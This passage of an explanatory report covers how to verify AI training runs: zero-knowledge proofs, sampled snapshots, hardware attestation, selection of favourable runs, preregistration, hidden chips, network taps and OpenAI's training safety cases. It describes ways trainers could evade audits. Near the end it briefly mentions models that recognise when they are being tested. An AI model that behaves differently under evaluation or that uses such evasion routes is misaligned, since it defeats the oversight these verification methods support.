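The obstacle is the cost of producing the proof. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that existing methods would multiply a training run's computation by about 500,000. At that rate, proving the $500 of training in the contract would cost $250 million.

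### Turning training into equations

A proof system checks a long list of equations, known as constraints, that hold for the numbers in an honest run. Suppose a weight is 0.500, its gradient is 0.200 and the learning rate is 0.1. Plain gradient descent lowers the weight by 0.1 × 0.200 = 0.020, to 0.480. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the trainer writes everything in thousandths. The constraint for this update is

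1,000 × (old weight − new weight) = learning rate × gradient

and the numbers satisfy it, because 1,000 × (500 − 480) = 100 × 200. Further constraints link the old weight to the hash of the previous state, the new weight to the hash of the next state, and the gradient to a batch from the committed dataset. The verifier sees the hashes but not the weights, the gradient or the batch.

The trainer then encodes all the constraints as a claim that two polynomials are equal, which is true only if every constraint holds. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. Proof systems often choose from more than 10⁷⁶ points, so if the trainer has to commit to the polynomials and then evaluate them at a random point, a false claim has almost no chance of passing, even with billions of constraints. The trainer mixes in random numbers so that the values it discloses reveal no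 private information. It can also derive the random point from a hash of its commitments, which lets it publish a single proof that anyone can check.

Some operations need a detour. A proof system can't divide directly, so the trainer supplies the result and the constraints check it by multiplication. ZkAudit, the system presented in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, accepts b as the rounded value of a/c if

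2a + c = 2cb + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c

For 17/5 = 3.4, the right answer b = 3 gives 39 = 30 + 9, and the remainder of 9 is allowed. The wrong answer b = 4 would need a remainder of −1. With rounding to the nearest number, one small image classifier had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.4% of images, compared with 59.1% when the system always rounded down. For functions such as exponentials, the constraints require each input-output pair to appear in a fixed table.

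The first proofs of training appeared in 2023. One covered small models such as logistic regression. Another, zkDL, reached tens of millions of parameters but left out softmax, the function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. ZkAudit added softmax in 2024. For MobileNet v2, an image classifier, proving one update from a single image took 48 seconds to 5½ minutes, and checking the proof took 10 milliseconds. Each extra binary digit of precision roughly doubled the proving time. On three image datasets, training with whole numbers lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points.

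### One proof for a fine-tuning run

Akgül and colleagues extend the method to fine-tuning language models. Once the trainer has published its dataset root, initial model hash and manifest hash, the proof takes shape as follows:

1. For each training step, the trainer proves that the batch came from the committed dataset, that the gradient follows from the batch, and that the optimizer updated the weights and its running averages correctly. The public part of the proof contains a hash of the state before the step and another of the state after it.
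2. The trainer combines these proofs in pairs. It proves that it has checked both proofs and that the second begins with the hash at which the first ends. The new proof replaces the other two.
3. It combines the new proofs in the same way until one is left. For 10,000 steps, this takes 14 rounds.
4. It publishes the last proof with the finished model. The verifier checks it against the commitments made before training.

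To reduce the work, Akgül and colleagues train only small added matrices, a common method called LoRA. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, LoRA freezes the original weights, about 16.8 million of them, and adds the product of two thin matrices, one with 8 rows and the other with 8 columns. These two matrices contain 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 trainable weights. A higher rank, which is 8 here, means more trainable weights.

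With texts of 2,048 tokens, proving one step took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, on a server with up to four GPUs. Doubling the length of the texts raised the 16.8 seconds to 40. The largest dataset had 200,000 examples in batches of 64, or 3,125 steps, so proving one pass through it would take about 15 hours. Combining 10,000 step proofs took another 8.7 minutes on four GPUs. The results are small and quick to check:

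| | One step | 10,000 steps | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the proof | 220 kilobytes | 2.6 megabytes | 4.1 megabytes |
| Time to check it on a laptop | 7.6 milliseconds | 132 milliseconds | 181 milliseconds |

The whole-number arithmetic and other approximations raised the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, by 2.2% at rank 8. Keeping the choice of batches secret made proving 6.4% slower. When Akgül and colleagues changed the learning rate during a run without declaring it, the proof failed.

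These times need independent confirmation. Akgül and colleagues do not name the model they fine-tuned or give its size. They also report epochs of 10,000 steps, although one pass through their dataset takes only 3,125. Their formula for the amount of work includes the trainable weights and the attention calculations but has no term for multiplying by the frozen weights. The gradient depends on those multiplications too, and they make up most of the computation in a large model.

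The proof also accepts small deviations to allow for the approximations. Akgül and colleagues report that attempts to exploit this margin failed. But trainers exploited the margin in Su and colleagues' distance test with considerable success, so someone else should try to exploit this one before a customer relies on the proof.

### Questions that nobody had asked before training

A proof of training remains useful after the run. Suppose a photographer later suspects that a model learned from her pictures. Under ZkAudit, she can ask the trainer a question, written as a function F. The trainer computes F(data, weights), publishes the answer and proves that it used the data and weights it had committed to. The photographer learns nothing about the dataset beyond that answer.

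F can test for similarity, whereas a hash tree finds only exact copies. On a dataset of 1,020 flower images, proving how similar each image was to a rights holder's picture cost $108 in computing, or about ten cents per image. At that price, searching a billion images would cost around $100 million.

The cost of an audit varies widely with the question. For a film recommender, ZkAudit estimated how highly the system ranked a given film, which could reveal whether the operator was suppressing it. An estimate accurate to within five percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42, and one accurate to within one point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. Testing how the recommender would have behaved with different training data cost $8,456, because the trainer had to prove two training runs.

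The trainer can refuse a question, and sometimes should, since F could print the whole dataset. The answers to many harmless questions can also be revealing when combined. A contract could therefore specify in advance what kinds of question the trainer must answer and how many. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture to outsiders.

### Committing to the model before the audit data appear

Whether a dataset contains a picture depends only on that dataset, but an auditor who measures accuracy or fairness wants to know how the model will treat people who were not in the audit data. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that many cryptographic audits prove only how a model performs on one fixed set of audit data.

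Such a result does carry over to new cases if the auditor draws the audit data independently of the model. Let n be the number of audit examples, drawn at random from the population of cases that matter. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the chance of a flattering score:

P(score on the audit data − true accuracy ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

With 1,000 examples, the probability that the score exceeds the true accuracy by five percentage points or more is at most e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. But this bound assumes that the model doesn't depend on the examples. If the trainer saw them before settling on a model, the bound no longer applies, and a valid proof of a high score may be very weak evidence of the model's true accuracy.

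In one experiment by Luck and colleagues, a model passed an audit with over 99% accuracy on the audit data but scored below 30% on new samples from the same population. The proof system and the commitments worked as designed. A proof of correct training would not have helped, because the trainer had chosen the training data. Luck and colleagues also examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, several because they were designed for audits on public datasets.

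The remedy is for the trainer to commit to its model and training data before the auditor draws and reveals fresh audit data. The trainer then proves how the committed model performs on those data. Luck and colleagues prove that such a protocol guarantees the property for the whole population, up to a small error that the parties can calculate.

The auditor then needs a steady supply of new data, because a test set that a trainer has largely seen is no longer safe for auditing that trainer's next model. Replacing the test set is inconvenient for an auditor of chatbots and expensive for one who needs labelled medical scans. The auditor must also limit repeat attempts. If each audit has a 0.7% chance of passing a model that should fail, a trainer that returns with 100 slightly different models has up to a 50% chance of getting one through.

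Finally, customers need to know that the company is using the model that passed. The trainer can prove that each answer came from the committed model, but this requires a proof for every query. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that such proofs have historically been many orders of magnitude slower than producing the answer, although research groups have been closing the gap over the past two years.

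### Proving times for larger models

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues collected figures for several earlier systems. ZKML and zkLLM prove that a model's output came from committed weights, while VeriLoRA proves fine-tuning steps. The table also includes the two systems described above.

| System | What one proof covers | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | One output | A GPT-2 with 81 million parameters | About 1 hour |
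| zkLLM | One forward pass | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA fine-tuning step | OPT-13B, 13 billion parameters | About 250 seconds |
| ZkAudit | One update from one image | MobileNet v2 | 48–328 seconds |
| Akgül and colleagues | One LoRA fine-tuning step | Not named | 17–31 seconds |

The tests used different hardware and different amounts of data, so the table gives only a rough idea of progress. At VeriLoRA's speed, a fine-tuning job of 10,000 steps would take 29 days to prove on one GPU, or less if several GPUs proved different steps in parallel. Pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text, is much harder to prove because it changes every weight.

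All these systems use whole-number arithmetic. GPUs normally train with rounded floating-point numbers, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from ordinary training. To prove that its finished model came from the run, a trainer has to either train in the proof system's arithmetic or accept numerical differences within a set tolerance.

### Random snapshots of a frontier run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only a random sample of a frontier pre-training run, using the same arithmetic as the GPUs. Before training, the trainer commits to the dataset, the initial weights and a machine-readable description of a training step. The verifier then picks random records from the dataset, and the trainer runs one full step on them and proves that the step followed the description. This first proof links the description to software that actually runs.

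During training, the trainer publishes Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate numbers in every layer at every step. The verifier picks a step and an operation only after the trainer has fixed the roots for that part of the run. The trainer reloads the weights, repeats the step on its own GPUs and proves that the results match both the roots and the declared calculation. The verifier never receives the weights, the data or the model's design, but can tell how many layers the model has.

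The roots all come from the trainer, so the proposal adds an independent source of evidence. A recording device on the network hashes the data that pass between machines, and the proofs have to agree with those hashes. The device can't record traffic between GPUs inside the same machine.

#### Checking a sample of each multiplication

Most of the computation in training is multiplying large matrices, and if the entries are whole numbers, a verifier can check the result quickly. To test whether C = A × B, the verifier picks a random list of numbers r and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. For matrices with n rows and n columns, this takes about 3n² multiplications instead of n³, and a wrong C almost never passes. The test is unreliable with floating-point arithmetic, because the two sides round at different points and can differ even when C is right.

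Under the proposal, the verifier therefore recalculates a random sample of the entries in C. One multiplication in a model with 405 billion parameters produces about 34 million entries, and the verifier checks 4,605 of them. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of the wrong ones is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about one in 10²⁰. But if only ten entries are wrong, the chance of finding any of them is about 0.14%.

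Sampling the steps creates the same difficulty on a larger scale. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a proof of one operation would cost $12, and a proof that samples every operation in a step would cost $14,000. For a run of 100,000 steps, they suggest 10,000 proofs of single operations, 600 proofs of one to six layers and ten proofs of full steps. These would cost $326,000, or about 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. But if a trainer altered a single step, there would be only a one in 10,000 chance of that step getting a full proof. Full proofs of every step would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the training budget.

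Even that may be too low, because the estimate for a full step assumes a slice of 2,048 tokens, while a training step at this scale processes millions.

Sampled proofs are thus about as weak as sampled replays against a trainer that needs to alter only a few steps. Their advantage is secrecy, and they are also better suited to broad claims, such as how much data was used. If a trainer used twice as much data as it had declared, half of its batches would contain undeclared records, and seven random checks would catch it with a probability of 1 − 2⁻⁷, or about 99%. Each proof can also include a running total of computation and fail if the total exceeds a limit set before training.

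#### What exists so far

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured how much making training repeatable slows it down. On eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs, deterministic training of a Llama model with 7 billion parameters took 1.6% longer with texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% longer with texts of 8,192. They also tested how GPUs add up numbers held on different chips. When a model's layers are split across the GPUs in one machine, which is common in frontier training, the deterministic settings they tried reduced communication speed by 64% to 89%. They propose a custom program to avoid this slowdown.

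Estimates of the computation needed for proving assume about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition, although the true number could be between 50 and 150. They also assume a proving speed that may be optimistic. Nobody has yet proved a full training step for a language model in the GPUs' own arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this the riskiest part of the plan, and their first target is a model with one million parameters. If such a proof turns out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

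They think a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, and they list 13 open problems. In a Manifund funding request, *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, a team member asks for about $8,000 a month to work on the theory and says the experiments and prototypes are still to come.

The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Both are increasingly important for frontier models. Storage is another difficulty. One copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 gigabytes, so the trainer would keep only the weights from the last 100 steps, which take up 81 terabytes. The trainer would have to retrain from a saved checkpoint to prove an older step.

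As with exact replay, faulty hardware could make an honest trainer fail. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect such hardware to flip bits without warning about 100 to 1,000 times in a run of this size.

### Attestation by protected hardware

A chip can also sign a statement about the program it ran. Some processors have a protected area, called an enclave, that the rest of the computer cannot read or change. When a program starts there, the chip hashes (or "measures") the program's code and settings. It signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. A verifier checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the agreed program. If the program also hashes the files it reads and writes, the signed statement can link a dataset to a finished model.

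Akgül and colleagues tried this alongside their proofs. They put the software that selects batches and records the training in an enclave, which signed a hash of the code together with settings such as the rank and the learning-rate schedule. Training took 3% to 6% longer. The activations and gradients stayed outside the enclave, so the attestation covered the program and its settings but not the arithmetic, which the proof covered.

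To attest the arithmetic as well, a trainer would have to protect the GPUs and the connections between them. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, NVIDIA's current protection, Confidential Compute, lacks the interface and the speed to hash traffic between GPUs continuously.

A verifier that accepts an attestation trusts the manufacturer to have designed the chip properly and kept its keys safe. It also trusts the chip's built-in software and the measured program, since a signed program can still be faulty. And it must trust that the trainer, which has the chip in its own building, has not extracted the key. Anyone who extracted the key could sign false statements about any number of runs.

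This may be acceptable to a company buying a fine-tuned model, but it is harder for rival governments to accept. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that a few firms own the designs of the relevant chips, and that an international agreement can't depend on any one firm's supply chain. They estimate that chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install. Open designs would avoid dependence on one company, but countries would first have to agree on them.

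### Comparing the three methods

The figures come from different models and machines, and those for random snapshots are mostly estimates.

| Method | Cost | What the verifier learns | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of random intervals | 2% of the training cost per verifier for 20 of 1,000 intervals, plus slower training if results must match exactly | The weights and data of the replayed intervals | Its own computer and the random draw |
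| Proof of every step | 17–31 seconds per fine-tuning step in Akgül and colleagues' tests | The result, the hashes and any settings the trainer publishes | The cryptography and the proof software |
| Proof of random snapshots | 2–10% added to training, plus about 0.33% for the proofs | The result, the hashes and the number of layers | The cryptography, the proof software, the random draw and the network recorder |
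| Attestation | 3–6% added to training when only part of the software is protected | The hash of the program and its signed settings | The chip's maker, its built-in software, the measured program and the physical security of the key |

Replay can also be made more private without new cryptography. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a way to check AI computation between parties that don't trust each other. Its tentative first choice is to examine random samples of committed records on computers with no outside connection. Small, simple devices compare the hashes and control what information leaves. Zero-knowledge proofs are the second choice, if they mature. In the $1,000 contract, the replays would still cost $10, but the parties would also have to pay for the isolated computer and someone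 to guard it.

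## Selected runs and undeclared training

A replay, a zero-knowledge proof or an attestation can at best show that the declared run took place as the trainer described it. The record of that run can be entirely accurate even if the trainer made 99 other runs and declared the one it liked best, trained the model further after the last committed checkpoint, or trained a second model that it never mentioned.

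### The best of 100 runs

Suppose the customer in the $1,000 contract judges the model by a benchmark. Each honest run of the same recipe starts from different random weights, so scores vary, with an average of 80% and a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a trainer that makes 100 runs and declares only the best can expect a score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or 82.5%. A trainer that makes only one run has about a 1 in 160 chance of scoring that high.

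To see where the 2.5 comes from, let Φ(z) be the chance that one run scores less than z standard deviations above the average. The chance that all n runs stay below that mark is Φ(z)ⁿ. For 100 runs, this is one half when Φ(z) is 0.9931, so the median best score is at z = 2.46. The mean is slightly higher, at 2.51, because a run occasionally scores exceptionally well.

| Runs | Training cost | Best run, standard deviations above average | Expected best score |
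|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 10 | $5,000 | 1.54 | 81.5% |
| 100 | $50,000 | 2.51 | 82.5% |
| 1,000 | $500,000 | 3.24 | 83.2% |

Whether the customer loses anything depends on why the scores differ. If some runs produce better models, training several and keeping the best is ordinary good practice. But if a model did well because the benchmark questions happened to suit it, its score will fall back to about 80% on new questions. If half of the variance comes from real differences in quality, the customer can expect about 81.25%. Testing the selected model on new questions gives an unbiased score in each case.

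A fresh test doesn't help when the trainer selects for one particular answer. If one run in 50 produces a model that rejects a certain loan applicant, the chance that at least one of 100 runs will do so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, and that model may be as accurate as the rest. Drawing the seed publicly after the commitment stops the trainer from searching over seeds, but the trainer can still try different architectures, settings and data-cleaning methods before committing.

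### Searching for a model and editing one

Chou and colleagues measured how far a trainer can steer a model's answers without making it noticeably less accurate. They start from a reference model, the one that an analyst with no stake in the outcome would choose. If L* is its loss on held-out data and ε is a tolerance such as 1%, another model f counts as equally good when

L(f) ≤ (1 + ε) · L*

Researchers call the models that meet this condition the Rashomon set. Chou and colleagues distinguish soft manipulation, where the trainer picks a convenient model from this set, from hard manipulation, where the trainer edits the parameters of a finished model. The table shows which audits they expect to reveal each kind if the developer doesn't falsify its documents.

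| What the auditor receives | Edited parameters | Selected model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Not detected | Not detected |
| The above and query access | Not detected | Not detected |
| The above, training data and code | Detected | Not detected |
| The above and a search plan registered beforehand | Detected | Detected |

Editing is the more powerful method. Chou and colleagues prove that if a model is flexible enough, a trainer can set its prediction for any one scored example to any value the model can produce, without changing its predictions for the others. Roughly, the model needs at least as many adjustable parameters as there are distinct examples, and many tree-based models and neural networks have that many.

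They tested this on four public datasets often used in fairness research: about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit (HELOC), 5,278 criminal defendants (COMPAS), 48,842 people from the US census (Adult) and 1,000 German loan applicants. They measured loss by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. With a tolerance of 1%, editing could reverse the decision for every person in the validation data except one in the census dataset. They made the edits for 40 people per dataset to confirm the calculation.

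For soft manipulation, they fitted about 2,400 to 2,800 models per dataset, varying the model type, settings, seed and data preparation. They then counted the people for whom at least one equally good model reversed the reference model's decision. The last column adds requirements for accuracy, realistic probabilities and similar approval rates across groups.

| Dataset | Tolerance 0.1% | Tolerance 1% | Tolerance 5% | Tolerance 1%, further requirements |
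|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 0% | 12.8% | 61.9% | 9.3% |
| COMPAS | 25.4% | 38.4% | 75.8% | 22.9% |
| Adult | 1.7% | 4.6% | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| German loans | 41.5% | 48.5% | 68.5% | 35.0% |

Each German applicant may need a different model to reverse their decision, so these figures don't mean that one model could reverse half of the decisions. The method therefore suits a trainer that cares about one case, such as a lender in a lawsuit. The tests used only tables of data, and language models may behave differently.

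A trainer can steer an overall estimate in the same way. Chou and colleagues trained models on 17,910 days of Californian wildfires, including 380 with extreme growth, and used them to predict how often such growth would have occurred in a pre-industrial climate. The reference model's estimate was that 32% of the risk was due to climate change. Equally good models gave estimates from −11% to 48%, and the further requirements only narrowed this range to between 1% and 32%. A company facing a claim for damages could therefore present an honestly trained model whose estimate of the effect of climate change is near zero. Nobody can check the predictions directly, because those fires did not happen in a pre-industrial climate.

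Comparing the selected model with a rival model doesn't reliably settle the matter either. An algorithm called Reconcile takes two models that disagree and uses known outcomes to correct them until they mostly agree. When Chou and colleagues chose the second model to reverse a particular decision, the reversal remained after reconciliation for 6.5% of people in the HELOC data and 42% in the German data. With a randomly chosen second model, the figures were 1.1% and 20%.

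### Registering the search

Chou and colleagues want trainers to register a search plan in advance that names the types of model, the range of settings, and the rule for choosing the final model. An auditor could then check whether the rule selects the model presented. Chou and colleagues consider this cheap and simple for a single analysis, such as expert evidence in court, but less suitable for products that change every month, because the goals change too. For those products, they recommend keeping dated versions so that a court can judge a disputed decision by the model that made it.

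Auditing a search takes more work than auditing a single run. If the trainer plans to make 100 runs and keep the one with the highest score, the auditor also has to verify that the other 99 scored lower. The trainer would have to commit to all 100 finished models, and the auditor would have to retest them and replay parts of every run. With 20 replays per run, this costs $1,000, only 2% of the $50,000 search.

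The plan also has to be narrow, because a plan that lets the trainer use their own judgement to choose any type of model permits the selection it is supposed to prevent.

### Heart trials before and after registration

For about two decades, medical researchers have had to register their plans for clinical trials, which face a similar problem. A trial may measure a dozen things, such as deaths, strokes and blood pressure. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit on each of 12 independent measures, it has a 26% chance of showing one on at least one of them. Researchers who choose their main measure afterwards can report that one as the result.

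Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at what happened when researchers had to name the main measure in advance. They searched for every large trial of a drug or dietary supplement for cardiovascular disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012. They counted trials as large if direct costs exceeded $500,000 a year, and chose them because nearly all large trials get published, whatever the result. They found 55 and recalculated the effect on the main measure in each.

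| Published | Trials | Registered before publication | Benefit | No clear effect | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 30 | 0 | 17 (57%) | 12 | 1 |
| 2000 or later | 25 | 25 | 2 (8%) | 22 | 1 |

Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the registered one. Without registration, the researchers might have reported those trials as successes, and the success rate could have been close to the earlier 57%. This is the study's best evidence that registration itself made a difference, because it comes from within the later group.

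The comparison between the two periods is weaker evidence, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. The sample is small, and much else changed around 2000. Ordinary treatment improved, which left less room for a new drug to help. The institute became more closely involved in designing trials, and journals introduced stricter reporting standards. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out one explanation, that later trials compared new drugs with effective older ones instead of placebos, because about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods.

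In their list of trials, ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as weight, blood pressure or the state of the arteries, which are usually easier to change than the number of deaths or heart attacks. Only four of the later trials had a main measure of this kind. Without these trials, the early period still has about seven successes in 14 trials and the later one has one in 21, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the whole decline.

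Of the 25 later trials, 18 had received their first funding before the US registry opened in 2000, so many of them probably registered when the trial was already under way. Kaplan and Irvin checked only that registration came before publication, and they do not claim that registration caused the decline.

### Plans that nobody compares with the results

Registration doesn't stop researchers from reporting something other than what they registered. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with the plan made before the trial and sent the journal a correction letter whenever they found an undeclared change. The reporting rules they applied allow researchers to change a measure if the paper declares the change.

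Of the 67 trials, 58 needed a correction letter. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main measures and 55% of the planned secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 undeclared new measures per trial.

The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received. One of these, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, replied that interested readers could compare the plan with the paper themselves, which had taken Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. Editors at another journal objected that early plans can be poor and that registry entries are often vague or out of date. Those are good reasons to let researchers change a plan, as long as they disclose the change.

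The problem extends beyond five journals. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined earlier checks of 6,314 studies, nearly all of them medical, and estimated that 29% to 37% changed at least one main measure. Some of those studies may have disclosed the change, since many of the earlier checks didn't record whether they did.

Making the plan available to reviewers may not be enough. The same review mentions a trial in which medical journals sent peer reviewers information about the registration, with no measurable effect. *Discrepancy review* (2022) describes a pilot with 21 manuscripts in which journals gave one reviewer the specific task of comparing the plan with the manuscript. Authors addressed most of the reviewers' comments. The pilot had no comparison group, but it suggests that a register of search plans for AI models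 would need someone assigned to check the plans.

Checking a result against its plan should be easier in AI than in medicine. A trainer can write the plan in code, with exact settings and a rule for choosing among runs, and a program can compare the result with the plan in seconds.

A trainer can rehearse before it registers a plan. Researchers who register a drug trial in time can't know the result, because they haven't yet treated the patients. A trainer, by contrast, usually has its data already, so it can make 100 private runs, find out which recipe tends to give the answer it wants, and register a plan that contains only that recipe. If a public draw then sets the seed, the trainer can't be sure of the exact result, but it still knows what to expect from the recipe. To rule out such rehearsals, an auditor needs to know what else the trainer's computers were doing.

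### Training outside the record

An auditor needs the same knowledge to find training that continued after the committed run. A customer who receives the weights can detect this by hashing them and comparing the hash with the last committed state, but the trainer could deliver the committed version and keep training a copy. That is harmless for most customers, but the copy may be the main concern for a government that has forbidden certain kinds of training. It could also be cheap to make, since ten more intervals of training would cost $5 in the contract.

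One way to look for undeclared training is to add up the work the trainer's chips could have done and subtract the work it has declared. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips, which provide 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can account for 95% of this, 36,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the $500 training run takes 250 chip-hours, so the company could have hidden 144 such runs in the gap, but not a run that needed all its chips for a week. This accounting therefore helps limit very large runs but can't rule out small fine-tuning jobs or modest rehearsals.

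*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that a chip's built-in software occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would later examine snapshots from randomly chosen chips, and the developer would have to produce a record of the training that produced each one. A snapshot from an undeclared run would have no matching record. If 1% of all snapshots came from such runs, checking 299 random snapshots would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The proposal also required governments to track chips from the factory onwards, because inspectors can't take snapshots from a chip they don't know about.

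### Chips that inspectors don't know about

Later proposals added many other sources of evidence. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals. The most detailed, a 2025 review by Scher and Thiergart of ways to verify international AI agreements, lists up to a hundred measures. Measures for known data centres include cameras, inspectors, sensors on power and network cables, and repeating declared work. Measures for finding unknown data centres include satellite images, electricity records, whistleblowers and tracking where AI researchers work.

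Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into three parts: monitoring the chips in known facilities, making sure that new chips go to such facilities, and finding existing chips that are elsewhere. They expect the first two to remain feasible. If monitoring a facility fails, inspectors can cut off its power. New chips are fairly easy to follow because a few companies dominate production. One company makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and three make the fast memory they need.

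Finding hidden chips is the weak point, and it gets harder as more efficient training reduces the number of chips needed for dangerous models. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the facilities that house only 15% of the total. Governments could find more, since Epoch AI relied on public sources and looked only for large sites. Even so, somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

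### Recording the traffic

For known facilities, Naci Cankaya's 2026 draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* combines several of these ideas in a system for rival governments. Its isolated computers came up earlier as a way to make replay more private. The full proposal starts with the network cables and works as follows:

1. Small recording devices, called network taps, hash all the data that enter or leave a group of servers. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the company that owns the servers keeps the data.
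2. The company writes a list of the jobs it ran and the hashes that belong to each job.
3. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the company loads the matching data into isolated computers inside its own building.
4. Each side has its own computer there, and a third party may have one too. Each computer repeats the declared job and compares the result with the recorded data. A verdict leaves the building only if the computers agree.

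Undeclared training has to get data in and results out. If the company leaves the job off its list, some of the recorded traffic won't match any declared job. If it lists the job as something else, repeating the declared job won't produce the recorded data. As with replays of a long run, the number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. If 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the records are false.

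The system is easiest to use on servers meant only to run finished models. Training a large model moves far more data between servers, so the taps would have to surround the whole cluster or sample very fast internal connections. In the discussion below the draft, its author suggests starting with servers that run finished models and relying on after-the-fact audits until methods for verifying training are ready. That would already make it harder to train secretly on servers declared for other uses.

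The draft leaves the search for hidden chips to others. Its author agrees with a reader that the problem is important and has to be solved first, but considers it more political than technical.

### False alarms

A failed check doesn't show what caused the failure. Cankaya's draft mentions an attempt to cheat, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, and an error in the checking software as possible causes. Cheaters who can blame a malfunction have much less reason to fear detection, but the agreement will soon collapse if governments treat every malfunction as a violation.

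Readers of the draft argued that the problem is worse because the system would also use AI models to judge whether a recorded job served a forbidden purpose, and these models will sometimes be wrong. A cheat might not need to avoid detection if false alarms have led the verifier to ignore real violations too.

Suppose the system screens a million jobs a day, of which ten are forbidden, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. Even if it catches all ten, it also raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of alarms are real. A second, independent check with the same error rate would leave about one false alarm and the ten real ones. But the second check may not be independent, because two AI models may wrongly flag the same harmless jobs.

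The draft proposes testing the system before using it, so that both sides know which false alarms are typical. They would also agree in advance on a series of steps, each revealing more of the company's data, until they can attribute the failure to a fault or to cheating. The draft doesn't specify the steps or who would decide, and treats this as partly a political question. One reader objected that politics can't settle it, because the detector's error rate limits what any procedure can establish, no matter who runs it.

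The objection is strongest for judgements about purpose. When a repeated computation doesn't match the record, investigators can at least repeat it on other machines. The verifier's equipment was at fault if the mismatch disappears; otherwise the record is wrong, which could be due to a false declaration or a bit flipped during the original job. Such flips are common enough in frontier training that even an honest company would have some mismatches to explain. The two sides would have to agree on how many to excuse, and a company that knew the number could keep its false declarations within that limit.

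## What developers and laws require before and after training

Most of the methods described so far exist only as prototypes or proposals. The rules that AI developers and governments had adopted by December 2026 rely mainly on written arguments, company documents and outside experts. Some rules apply before or during training, but these usually require a safety plan or a promise, and seldom a record of the exact data, code and seeds.

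### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation should ideally be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term goal because it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

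The proposal extends a rule in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). That rule required safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, but only models with "Critical" capability also needed them during development.

The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn published a summary of the new procedure by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

1. The training team writes the safety case. It covers how the team trains the model to behave as intended, isolates it from other systems and monitors the run.
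2. Another team member writes a dissent report, which looks for weaknesses in the case and assesses the risk separately. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. During the run, training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, the company starts its plan for pausing all the affected runs.

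Auditors should get enough access to check the case.

It helps a verifier that the team sets some limits before it sees the results. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives the example of a model that recognises when it is being tested. Developers should track this and set thresholds that block further progress. A team that chose the threshold afterwards could pick one that the model had already met. An auditor who reads the case a year later therefore needs to know that the threshold was there from the start, which OpenAI could prove by publishing a hash of the case before the run.

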